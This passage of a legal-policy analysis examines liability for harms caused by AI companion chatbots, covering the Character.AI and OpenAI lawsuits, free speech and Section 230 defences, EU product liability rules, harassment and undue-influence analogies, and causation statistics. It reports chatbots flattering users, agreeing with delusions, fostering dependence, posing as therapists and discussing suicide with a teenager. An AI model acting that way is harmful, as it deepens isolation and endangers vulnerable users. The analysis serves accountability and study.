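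Judge Anne Conway made the same distinction in Garcia's case. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects she listed were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, but she reasoned that even if those conversations were what harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

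That last step is generous to plaintiffs, since almost any harmful reply depends on some design choice. A court that applied the reasoning broadly could turn every complaint about words into a complaint about design. The list is also awkward because its mannerisms included stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which reach the user as text, so the judge had already counted one style of speech as design.

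The judge also accepted that the company could owe Sewell a duty. Florida law doesn't normally make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide, and nobody claimed that the company had custody of him. But on Garcia's account, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control by releasing the app. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. The deceptive-practices claim also survived. It concerned characters that insisted they were real people or posed as therapists. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, for which Florida courts typically require physical contact and conduct aimed at the person suing.

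The order did not decide that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Those questions were for a trial.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

The case did not go to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms or ask to reopen it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the details and that the filings contained no admission of liability. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the settlement covered five cases.

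After families began to sue, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with its characters and let them create only one-time stories or videos. This removed the relationship itself, which filtering replies could not have done. The lawsuits may have contributed to the decision, but it is impossible to tell how much, because senators were investigating the company in the same period.

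On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it found no buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. It also names Disney as the buyer of a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and certain other assets, for $20 million. The bankruptcy court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer.

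Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and makes the people suing it wait alongside its other creditors. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often take the business free of old claims. Both rules are hard on people with relational harms, which may take years to recognise. If someone realises in 2028 that they lost friendships because of the app, the platform may already belong to a new owner, and the company that designed it may have no money left.

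As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a user's death, delusions or dependence. The rulings so far concern what plaintiffs may try to prove.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents are still suing OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Their complaint covers the product as a whole as well as its dangerous replies about suicide. They allege that OpenAI fostered dependence through stored memory, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery and constant availability, and failed to warn families of the danger.

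Many similar suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, had filed a dozen complaints against the company in California with other lawyers before it added four more on 14 October 2026. Many of the earlier complaints are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which brings related cases from across the state before one judge. Some plaintiffs are adults. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Most of the state laws' clauses on dependence would not protect an adult like him, but product liability law has no age limit.

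On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text but were filed separately. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so nine state courts may now reach different answers to much the same questions.

The states' main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix describe it, is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite statements to parents, the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also claim that the company collected children's data without proper consent. The harms they describe are mostly physical or could lead to physical injury, such as help with violence or suicide and bad medical advice, but they also include encouraging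 delusions. The states cite flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

Dependence is therefore part of the alleged defect in a suit like the Raines' and supporting evidence for the states' main claim. The states have chosen a claim that is easier to prove, since they have to show that a statement was misleading, and under many consumer protection laws an attorney general doesn't need to prove that it injured any particular person. But a company can correct a misleading statement without changing its app. A claim of this kind would hardly apply to an app truthfully advertised as a companion that many people find hard to leave.

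Suits over misleading safety claims could still expose the limits of per-output testing. According to the Raines, GPT-4o did worse in OpenAI's own self-harm tests in conversations of several turns than on single prompts. If a company knew about a gap like that and based its assurances to parents on the single-prompt score, it would mislead parents whose children talk to the chatbot for hours. A court could find the assurances misleading without deciding how warm a chatbot may be.

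OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, saying that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

The argument about the terms of use is weaker than the one about the referrals, because product makers usually have to plan for misuse they can foresee, and a teenager ignoring the terms is easy to foresee. Each of the 100 or so referrals was a correct reply, but together they suggest that the same danger came up about 100 times and the system kept responding in a way that had not worked. A jury could take the number as proof of care or neglect, depending on whether it looks at the individual replies or the pattern.

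In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence suits a case about one user's crime against strangers better than a design claim, where the usual question is whether the company could foresee this kind of harm to some users. If courts accepted it widely, it would also reward companies for not looking for patterns across conversations, because a company that checks each reply on its own could truthfully say that it never saw one.

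### Flattery as design and as speech

Judge Conway's distinction between design and expression works well for a missing age check, which is plainly design, and for a character's opinion about death, which is plainly expression. It works less well for sycophancy, which is both, because a company produces it through training but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

A plaintiff who wants to call it design can point out that it isn't tied to any idea. A sycophantic model will praise one user's plan to leave a job and another's plan to stay in the same job. Testers can measure this by showing the model a set of claims twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's:

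S = Pr(agrees | the user's claim) − Pr(agrees | the same claim from a stranger)

If the model agrees with 70% of the claims in the first case and 40% in the second, S is 0.3. The claims are identical, so the difference can't come from their content. A plaintiff who showed that an earlier version of the same model had a much lower S would have good evidence of a safer alternative, without having to ask the court to condemn any opinion.

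OpenAI or another defendant would reply that S injures nobody. The injury comes from particular replies, such as agreeing that a user's neighbours are spying on them, and not from agreement on harmless matters such as whether soup needs salt. The jury will read the transcript of the harmful reply and may well punish the company for what the chatbot said. Free speech law protects an advice columnist who flatters every reader to sell more papers, and a verdict that forced companies to lower S would change what their chatbots tell millions of people.

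The plaintiff has the better argument when the evidence concerns a tendency of the chatbot. A chatbot with a low S can still express any opinion, including agreement with the user, so reducing S doesn't suppress any idea. If the only evidence is a handful of replies that the jury finds repellent, the claim is about expression, however the complaint labels it. Judge Conway's treatment of human mannerisms suggests that the Florida court would have treated sycophancy as a matter of design too.

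Flattery is not defective merely because it is a design choice. For most adults the risk may be small and the utility is real, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery had only a small effect and that many people preferred it. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that the company knew which users were deteriorating, or could have found out at little cost, and flattered them anyway.

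### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits damages claims as well as censorship, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to punish it. Character Technologies relied heavily on this protection. According to a summary by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company's motion argued that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media and technology companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also invoked its users' right to receive speech, which a ruling for Garcia might have curtailed by forcing changes to the chatbots.

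Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were similar. The judge drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case. A company expresses its own choice when it writes software to remove a certain kind of post, but it is less clear that any person has chosen the message if the company leaves the decision to a language model.

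*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls the ruling's analysis cursory and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the court as uncomfortable with a new area of law and stresses the words "at this stage". Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the decision, and other judges do not have to follow it.

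The critics are probably right that the refusal can't last as a general rule. If a state banned chatbots from discussing abortion, users would lose access to ideas, and it would be strange if the First Amendment didn't apply because a machine had arranged the words. But that doesn't settle a case like Garcia's. Checking a user's age or giving parents a way to report a problem has little to do with what a chatbot says, and the First Amendment doesn't protect a business that misleads its customers about safety. Claims about warmth and flattery are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment defense, and they are also the closest to relational harm.

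Section 230 is less likely to help. It protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but doesn't cover information that the service helped to create, even in part. Character.AI has the best case for protection because users write the names and descriptions of many characters. Yet Garcia alleged that these characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's model, with no third party involved. The free speech and Section 230 defences are also hard to combine, because a company that calls a reply its own expression can't easily claim that someone else provided it. Character Technologies avoided some of this difficulty by basing its free speech argument on users' rights.

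Social media companies have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than chatbot companies, but a jury has still found against them over design. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles awarded $6 million to a woman identified as K.G.M., who said that companies including Meta had deliberately made their platforms addictive and damaged her mental health. Hers was the first of three test cases in a group of suits by about 1,600 plaintiffs. The next case never reached a verdict. Meta settled before the trial (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*), and Snap settled during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

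One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that ordinary people can be persuaded to blame a product for harm that built up over years, without pointing to an illegal post. Courts have been less receptive to claims by those harmed indirectly. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. The ruling is discouraging for chatbot users' friends and relatives, who can also suffer when the user withdraws from them.

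K.G.M.'s lawyers could ask a jury to judge endless scrolling and notifications separately from the posts, because those features work the same way whatever the posts contain. That separation is harder for chatbot plaintiffs, because the feature that keeps someone talking is often the conversation itself. Section 230 is therefore less of an obstacle for them than it was for K.G.M., but the First Amendment is a greater one.

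### The EU's new product liability rules

Europeans will soon have a clearer legal basis for such claims. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, although courts can presume some of this in difficult cases. They don't have to prove that the company was careless.

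Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on the user's phone or on a company's servers. That settles for Europe whether an app is a product or a service, a question the Florida court could answer only in part. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product. A user harmed by a small companion app might therefore be able to claim against the company behind the underlying model, if the defect was in the model.

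The directive's preamble draws a line similar to the one between design and expression. It says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column. The column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on.

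Comparing a chatbot's replies to the newspaper column in the horseradish case would be a weak defense for the company, because producing replies is what a chatbot is for, while a newspaper works equally well whatever is printed in it. If training makes a chatbot agree with a user's delusions, the software is working badly, and the fault will appear in other conversations too. A claim over one wrong answer would be closer to the horseradish case. European courts have not yet decided how to classify chatbots.

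A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, the particular needs of its intended users, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use, though a court may reduce the damages if the user was also at fault. Because the test includes the safety that the law requires, a breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, or of the KIDS Act if legislators adopt it, could help to show that an AI companion was defective.

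The damage requirement is harder to meet. The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the preamble, such damage should be medically certified, affect general health and potentially require treatment, with reference to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. That classification includes depression, anxiety disorders and gaming disorder, but it has no specific entry for dependence on a chatbot, which a doctor would have to place in a residual category for addictive behaviours. Loneliness and lost friendships would not qualify on their own because they are not illnesses.

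If the divorced man downloaded his companion before 9 December 2026, the old rules would generally apply, unless the company later changed the product so substantially that the law treated it as new. Replacing the underlying model might be such a change. Under the new rules, he could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder, including the cost of therapy and lost earnings. He could not claim for losing contact with friends unless his country's law compensated that loss as a consequence of the illness.

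## Liability for a course of conduct, and proof of what it caused

Even with a diagnosed anxiety disorder, the divorced man would have to persuade a court that six months of affectionate messages amounted to one wrong and had made him ill. Courts already treat a series of small acts by an abusive boss, creditor or husband as one wrong, but it is usually harder to prove what those acts caused.

### Insults at work

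In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Teresa Harris, a manager at an equipment rental company whose president often insulted her over two and a half years. He suggested in front of colleagues that they negotiate her pay rise at a Holiday Inn. The lower courts rejected her discrimination claim because the remarks had not seriously affected her psychological well-being.

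The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that harassment is illegal if it is "severe or pervasive" enough to create a workplace that the victim finds hostile or abusive and that a reasonable person would too. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was humiliating and whether it interfered with work. Fairly mild conduct can therefore qualify if it happens often enough, and the employee doesn't have to fall ill first.

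Justice Antonin Scalia joined the decision but complained that the Court listed factors without saying how much of each a plaintiff needs. He wrote that negligence is vague too, but only people who have suffered harm can sue for it, whereas here the vague word "abusive" is the test of whether there was any legal harm.

Employees must normally file a discrimination charge within 180 or 300 days. For a dismissal, that period starts on the day it happens. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a hostile work environment can't be tied to a single day, because it consists of separate acts that together form one unlawful practice. An employee who files in time for any one of those acts can recover for them all. In one of the court's examples, harassment takes place on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401. A charge filed in time for the act on day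 401 also covers the first hundred days if that act belongs to the same pattern. The employer can end the pattern by intervening between the acts, and a court can limit the claim if the employee's unreasonable delay has harmed the employer.

A version of this law for chatbots would put the provider in the employer's place and would have to protect something other than equal treatment at work, such as a person's ability to keep up other relationships. The time limit would suit relational harm well, since a user could sue within 300 days of the latest reply in the pattern. But the requirement that the victim find the environment abusive would be a poor fit, because the man enjoyed his companion's messages.

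### Unwanted letters and controlling partners

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, which includes causing alarm or distress. A course of conduct requires at least two incidents. The person responsible must know that the conduct is harassment, or have information from which a reasonable person would realise it. Victims can claim damages for anxiety alone, without a diagnosis, and usually have six years to sue.

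Courts judge the incidents in a harassment case together. The Law Gazette's *Legal profession* reports a case about letters attacking a professional man's integrity, in which the court read the letters side by side and found an arguable campaign of harassment. But according to LCCSA's *R v James Daniel Curtis* (2010), six incidents over nine months in a volatile relationship, with aggression on both sides, were not a course of conduct amounting to harassment.

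A company can also harass someone by computer. Lisa Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier, but for months the company sent her bills and threatened to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies, despite her calls and letters. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that British Gas argued she should have taken the letters less seriously because they were computer-generated, and Lord Justice Jacob replied that people had programmed the computer.

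5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a summary by a barristers' chambers, adds that Ferguson didn't have to identify a senior person who knew about the letters, because it was enough that the company ought to have known. The Court of Appeal decided only that she had an arguable case, and British Gas then settled. The court also accepted that harassment must be grave, meaning "oppressive and unacceptable" and not just annoying.

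Like British Gas, a chatbot provider uses software to send messages that its staff may never see. The threshold is again the obstacle, because a nightly "I missed you" is hardly oppressive to someone who likes it. A user whose companion kept messaging after being asked to stop would have a much stronger case.

The UK Parliament's *Serious Crime Act 2015* comes closer to covering relational harm. Section 76 makes it a crime to engage repeatedly or continuously in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative if this has a serious effect on them and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life. The *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* explains that Parliament wanted to close a gap in the law around patterns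 of behaviour in ongoing relationships.

Parliament would have to amend section 76 to cover a chatbot provider, because the offender and victim must be "personally connected", for example through marriage, family or an intimate relationship. A company has no such connection to its customers, and the chatbot can't commit a crime because it isn't a legal person. Parliament would also have to decide whether isolating a user is enough if it causes no distress. The offence has a defence for someone who reasonably acted in what they believed were the victim's best interests, and a provider could use it if its chatbot discouraged a user from seeing a violent former partner. There is no time limit for prosecution, which would help if users recognised the harm only years later.

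### Gifts, contracts and wills

Undue influence lets a court undo a transaction rather than punish conduct or award damages for distress. The leading English case, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts.

A person can prove undue influence over a gift or contract in two ways. The first approach is to show that someone exerted improper pressure on them. *Undue Influence* (2002) explains that they then don't have to prove they would otherwise have refused. The second approach is to show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party shows that the decision was free. Under the second approach, no single conversation has to be improper, because the history of the relationship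 makes the transaction suspicious.

Suppose a widow spends €20,000 on virtual gifts for her AI companion after a year of daily conversations. She might argue that she trusted the companion and that nobody would spend that much on them without being influenced. The provider received the money and controlled the companion, so a court could reasonably treat the companion's influence as the provider's. The court would still have to accept that people can place legally relevant trust in software, which goes further than the existing cases.

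She would have less protection if she left her house to the provider in her will. English courts don't presume undue influence over wills, so her family would have to prove coercion. The claim is so hard to prove that lawyers rarely make it, according to The Gazette's *The Law Commission publishes recommendations to reform the law of wills*. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom* would let courts infer undue influence from evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. A record of a companion repeatedly criticising her children might then be enough for a court to infer it.

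Someone who wants to undo a gift generally has no fixed deadline but must act promptly once free of the influence that led to it. In an 1887 case, a woman who had given her property to a religious sisterhood lost her claim because she waited about six years after leaving. For a chatbot user, the delay might be counted from the day they stopped relying on the companion, which could be hard to identify. Even if the widow sued promptly, she could recover only her €20,000, although she had also neglected her friendships.

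### What the company knew and what the user wanted

None of these doctrines requires the wrongdoer to want to injure anyone, so the comparison doesn't fail just because a chatbot lacks human intentions. It is harder to make, though, because the doctrines usually involve a person who can see what is happening. Harris's boss knew what he was saying, and Ferguson had complained to British Gas. A chatbot provider may have no employee who has read a user's chats, and it won't receive complaints from a user who is content.

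The test of what a reasonable person "with the same information" would realise is therefore ambiguous. That information could be only what employees have read, which includes almost nothing about the man, or everything on the company's servers, which includes more about him than his friends know. A sensible middle course would be to ask what a reasonable company would have noticed in the records it already uses to run and improve the product, though even this would encourage some companies to keep fewer records.

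Consent is a more serious problem. In *James v Crown Prosecution Service* (2009), a man receiving social care had verbally abused a manager in several phone calls, and argued that those on the first two days shouldn't count because she had called him. The High Court rejected this, saying that a victim's choice to come near an abuser doesn't prevent a course of conduct, though it might affect whether the conduct is harassment. By the same reasoning, opening an app every evening wouldn't stop the replies from forming a course of conduct. But the man with the companion looked forward to its messages, unlike the manager, who hated the calls.

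The doctrine of undue influence handles consent better, because a court can set aside a gift that the giver wanted to make at the time if the relationship had compromised their judgment. A law on relational harm could likewise treat a user's agreement as weaker evidence of free choice when the provider had designed the relationship to produce that agreement. The law would need a clear limit, such as requiring proof that the user had tried to cut down their use. Otherwise it would cast doubt on whether any adult's affection for a chatbot was freely chosen.

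Harassment law also adds up acts that are usually at least slightly wrong in themselves, such as insults or baseless threats. The 2,000 sympathetic replies in the earlier example were each kind, so a court would have to find the wrong in how the provider arranged them, for instance in a companion that is warm when the user stays in and cold when the user goes out. Without such an arrangement, a court would have very little reason under these doctrines to call the series a wrong.

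### But-for causes and substantial factors

A claimant who has proved a wrong must usually also show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. American and English civil courts require proof that this is more likely than not. The divorced man would have to show that he probably wouldn't have become ill if the companion had lacked the defective feature. Showing that he got worse while using the companion would not be enough.

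The but-for test gives odd results when there are several sufficient causes. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have done so alone, neither is a but-for cause. California courts instead ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. In most cases the two tests give the same answer, because conduct that made no difference isn't a substantial factor. But a defendant can't escape liability just by naming other causes, such as a divorce. The courts have gone further for asbestos, allowing a cancer patient to succeed by showing that exposure to a company's product substantially increased the risk, without proving whose fibres started the tumour. A court could treat months of chatbot replies as a similar accumulated dose, though the evidence linking asbestos to cancer is far stronger than the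 evidence linking such replies to harm.

Courts traditionally regarded suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and a death. Many now make exceptions, for example when the defendant caused the mental illness that led to the suicide or had a duty to prevent it. In a 2008 English case, the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after a factory accident almost six years earlier. The judges reasoned that depression had impaired his capacity to choose. A chatbot may also have discussed suicide with the user shortly before the death, which would make the death easier for its provider to foresee than it was for that employer.

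Prior illness doesn't defeat a claim by itself. Defendants must take victims as they find them, so a company can be liable for a severe reaction that a healthier person wouldn't have had. But the company is liable only for the harm it added. If a user already had depression and would probably have needed two years of treatment anyway, the claim covers only treatment beyond that.

According to an article on CAFE, an American legal commentary site, Character Technologies raised both kinds of argument in the Setzer case, pointing to an accessible gun and the teenager's existing mental health problems. The case settled, so no jury weighed them. The article argues that focusing on the immediate cause of a death misses the slower damage to a person's ability to think freely. That would be a reason to recognise another kind of injury, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the chatbot caused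 it.

### Relative risk

Courts have faced similar problems with radiation and toxic chemicals, which usually leave no mark to show which cancers they caused. Experts therefore compare groups. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. The share of cases in the exposed group that would not otherwise have occurred is

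probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose a companion app has 200,000 adult users, and a feature that encourages them to stay home raises the share who develop an anxiety disorder in a year from 1% to 1.5%. The number of cases rises from 2,000 to 3,000, so the relative risk is 1.5 and the feature accounts for 1,000 of the 3,000 cases, or 33%. That share would be 50% at a relative risk of 2 and 67% at 3. A claimant with no other evidence therefore needs a relative risk above 2 to show that the feature was more likely than not the cause. At 1.5, all 3,000 people would lose, even though the feature made 1,000 of them ill.

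The formula can mislead about a particular person because it averages over everyone. Suppose 20,000 of the users already had few friends, and the feature tripled their cases from 400 to 1,200. Among everyone else, cases rose only from 1,600 to 1,800. The overall figure is still 33%, but it is 67% for users with few friends and 11% for everyone else, so a judge who applied the average to someone in either group would be wrong.

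The formula also counts only the net increase. If the feature kept 500 people from becoming ill and harmed 1,500 who would otherwise have stayed well, the total would still rise from 2,000 to 3,000, but the feature would have caused half of the cases, not a third. This could easily happen with companions, which seem to help some lonely people and harm others. The formula also leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but did so earlier or more severely because of the feature.

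The calculation also depends on a relative risk that reflects cause and effect. Comparing heavy and light users won't provide one, because unhappy people may use companions more. The published trials mostly report small changes in average scores, so courts can learn little from them about rates of serious illness. A claimant would do better to combine a well-estimated risk with evidence about their own life, such as medical records from before they downloaded the app.

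### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes this kind of proof easier for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. According to the directive's preamble, this can include new documents that the company compiles from its data, and courts can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable way. A court could therefore order a provider to compare users who had a feature with users who didn't, if the data exist. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. The company can also request evidence from the claimant, who may have to hand over private messages that show other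 problems in their life.

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court has to presume some of these in certain situations:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence it must disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
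- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that what they can't fully prove is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble says claimants can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works. It also treats a product without legally required logging as breaking a safety rule.

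Typical damage will be hard to establish at first. According to the preamble, courts should rely mainly on similar cases, and there are hardly any for chatbots. Anxiety and depression also have many common causes.

The rule on excessive difficulty is more promising, but its value depends on the country. German judges must ordinarily be convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains a lot from having to show only that it is likely. Irish judges already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the rule may change little there. With a relative risk of 1.5 and no evidence specific to the claimant, a claimant would struggle in either country, because a 33% chance of causation isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense.

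Proof of a defect may be easier to share between claimants. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device had failed. Users of the same chatbot version also share a design, so evidence that this design tends to isolate people could help them all prove a defect. Each user would still need to link the defect to their own illness.

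Lagodinsky and Vogelezang write that European victims face an "impossible evidentiary burden" and call for "conversational liability", under which companies and, in some cases, users would share responsibility. They don't account for the directive, which already eases the burden of proof and lets courts reduce damages for a user's own fault, but not for the contribution of a third party such as a negligent therapist. Their complaint is fairer for harms such as lost friendships, which the directive doesn't cover when they are the only harm.

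The directive's time limits suit slow injuries. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury took a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. But companies can escape liability by proving that the defect couldn't have been discovered with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence will become harder to use as research on companions accumulates.

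### What a chat log can prove

A complete log shows what the chatbot and user wrote, when they wrote it and often which model was running. It can reveal a pattern that nobody noticed at the time. If the divorced man told his companion about his plans on 60 evenings, an expert could compare its replies when he planned to stay in with its replies when he planned to go out. The company's records may also include safety flags, stored memories and product test results, which help to show what the company knew.

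The log is much weaker evidence about his life. When he wrote "I'm fine on my own", he may have been lying, joking or acting out a story. If he stopped mentioning his friends, he may have stopped seeing them or found other things to discuss. Phone records, the friends' own testimony and a therapist's notes could help, but they expose more of his private life. The log also omits conversations with other chatbots, and he may have deleted some of the chats.

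Experts can rerun parts of a log on a safer model, much as Moore and colleagues did with the chats of people who had experienced delusions. This can show that a safer reply was technically possible, but not how the man would have answered it. Every later message in the real log depends on his answer, so after a few turns the experts would be comparing what happened to him with a hypothetical conversation.

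Either side could also mislead a court by quoting selectively from 2,000 replies. The plaintiff's lawyer can pick ten alarming ones, and the company can pick ten that told the user to call a friend. A court should see how common each kind of reply was and how the proportions changed over the six months, as measured by a coding method that both sides can check.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

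When nobody can tell which users a feature harmed, legal rules have to determine who bears the cost of that uncertainty. The table continues the example of the app with 200,000 users, at an assumed cost of €10,000 per illness.

| | Relative risk of 1.5 | Relative risk of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who become ill | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Illnesses due to the feature | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost of those illnesses | €10 million | €40 million |
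| Company pays if each user must show that the feature was probably the cause | €0 | €60 million |
| Company pays if courts presume causation and it cannot rebut this | €30 million | €60 million |
| Company pays each user in proportion to risk | €10 million | €40 million |

Presumptions fit best when the company has the missing evidence and refuses to produce it, because the company can avoid the presumption by producing it. They fit less well when nobody knows whether the product caused the harm. At a relative risk of 1.5, an unrebutted presumption makes the company pay three times the cost of the harm it caused, which might lead it to withdraw a companion that helps many people.

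Liability in proportion to risk makes the company's total bill match the harm, so the company has the right incentive to remove the feature. But people whose illness the feature caused receive only a third of their loss, and people who would have become ill anyway receive the same share. In 2006 the House of Lords adopted a version of this rule for workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months because victims could no longer recover in full from one solvent employer. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of relative risk, which chatbot research hasn't yet produced for serious illness.

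A compensation fund can pay people without anyone deciding who caused each illness. The American vaccine injury programme, for example, is funded by a tax on each dose and presumes causation for listed injuries that appear within set periods. Under the directive, EU countries may use such schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. This could matter to users of a company like Character.AI, whose bankruptcy may leave little to pay claims.

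A fund for chatbot users would need a list of qualifying illnesses and some minimum evidence of use, or it would pay for a large share of ordinary anxiety and depression. A flat levy would also give providers no reason to build safer companions. Charging providers of riskier products more would fix this, but the fund would then need the evidence about risk that claimants lack. For now, a fund is best used to compensate people who have proved their case against a company that can't pay.

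## Measuring harm across conversations and over time

Someone would have to measure the risk before a fund could charge more for riskier AI companions, a court could consider a relative risk, or an auditor could check OpenAI's claims about its users' well-being. The unit of measurement limits what each of them can find out.

| Unit | What it can detect | Data needed | Who could audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
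| One reply | Forbidden content | The reply and the written policy | Anyone with the policy, the classifier and labelled examples |
| One conversation | Escalation, repeated pressure, effects of order | The whole transcript | Outside testers, who can use simulated users |
| One user over time | Growing dependence, withdrawal from other people | Linked records over months, and answers from the user | The company, or researchers with the user's consent or legal access |
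| A population of users | How common a harm is, and whether a feature changes it | A random sample, or groups formed at random | Independent auditors who can check the sampling and the raw counts |

A good result for one unit of analysis is weak evidence about the next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that a company can't call a chatbot safe for sustained use just because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample. They add that the same applies when the sample contains long conversations but the testers label only the final answer.

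### A running score for one conversation

A conversation-level measure can be as simple as a total that fades. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, built one to stop chatbots from helping people manipulate others, for example by planning messages that will get money out of a lonely date. The person it protects is therefore a third party, not the user, but the same arithmetic could track how a companion treats its user. At each turn t, a language model labels the risks it finds, and the software turns the labels into a score r. It then updates a running total c:

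c(t) = max(0, 0.85 × c(t − 1) + r(t))

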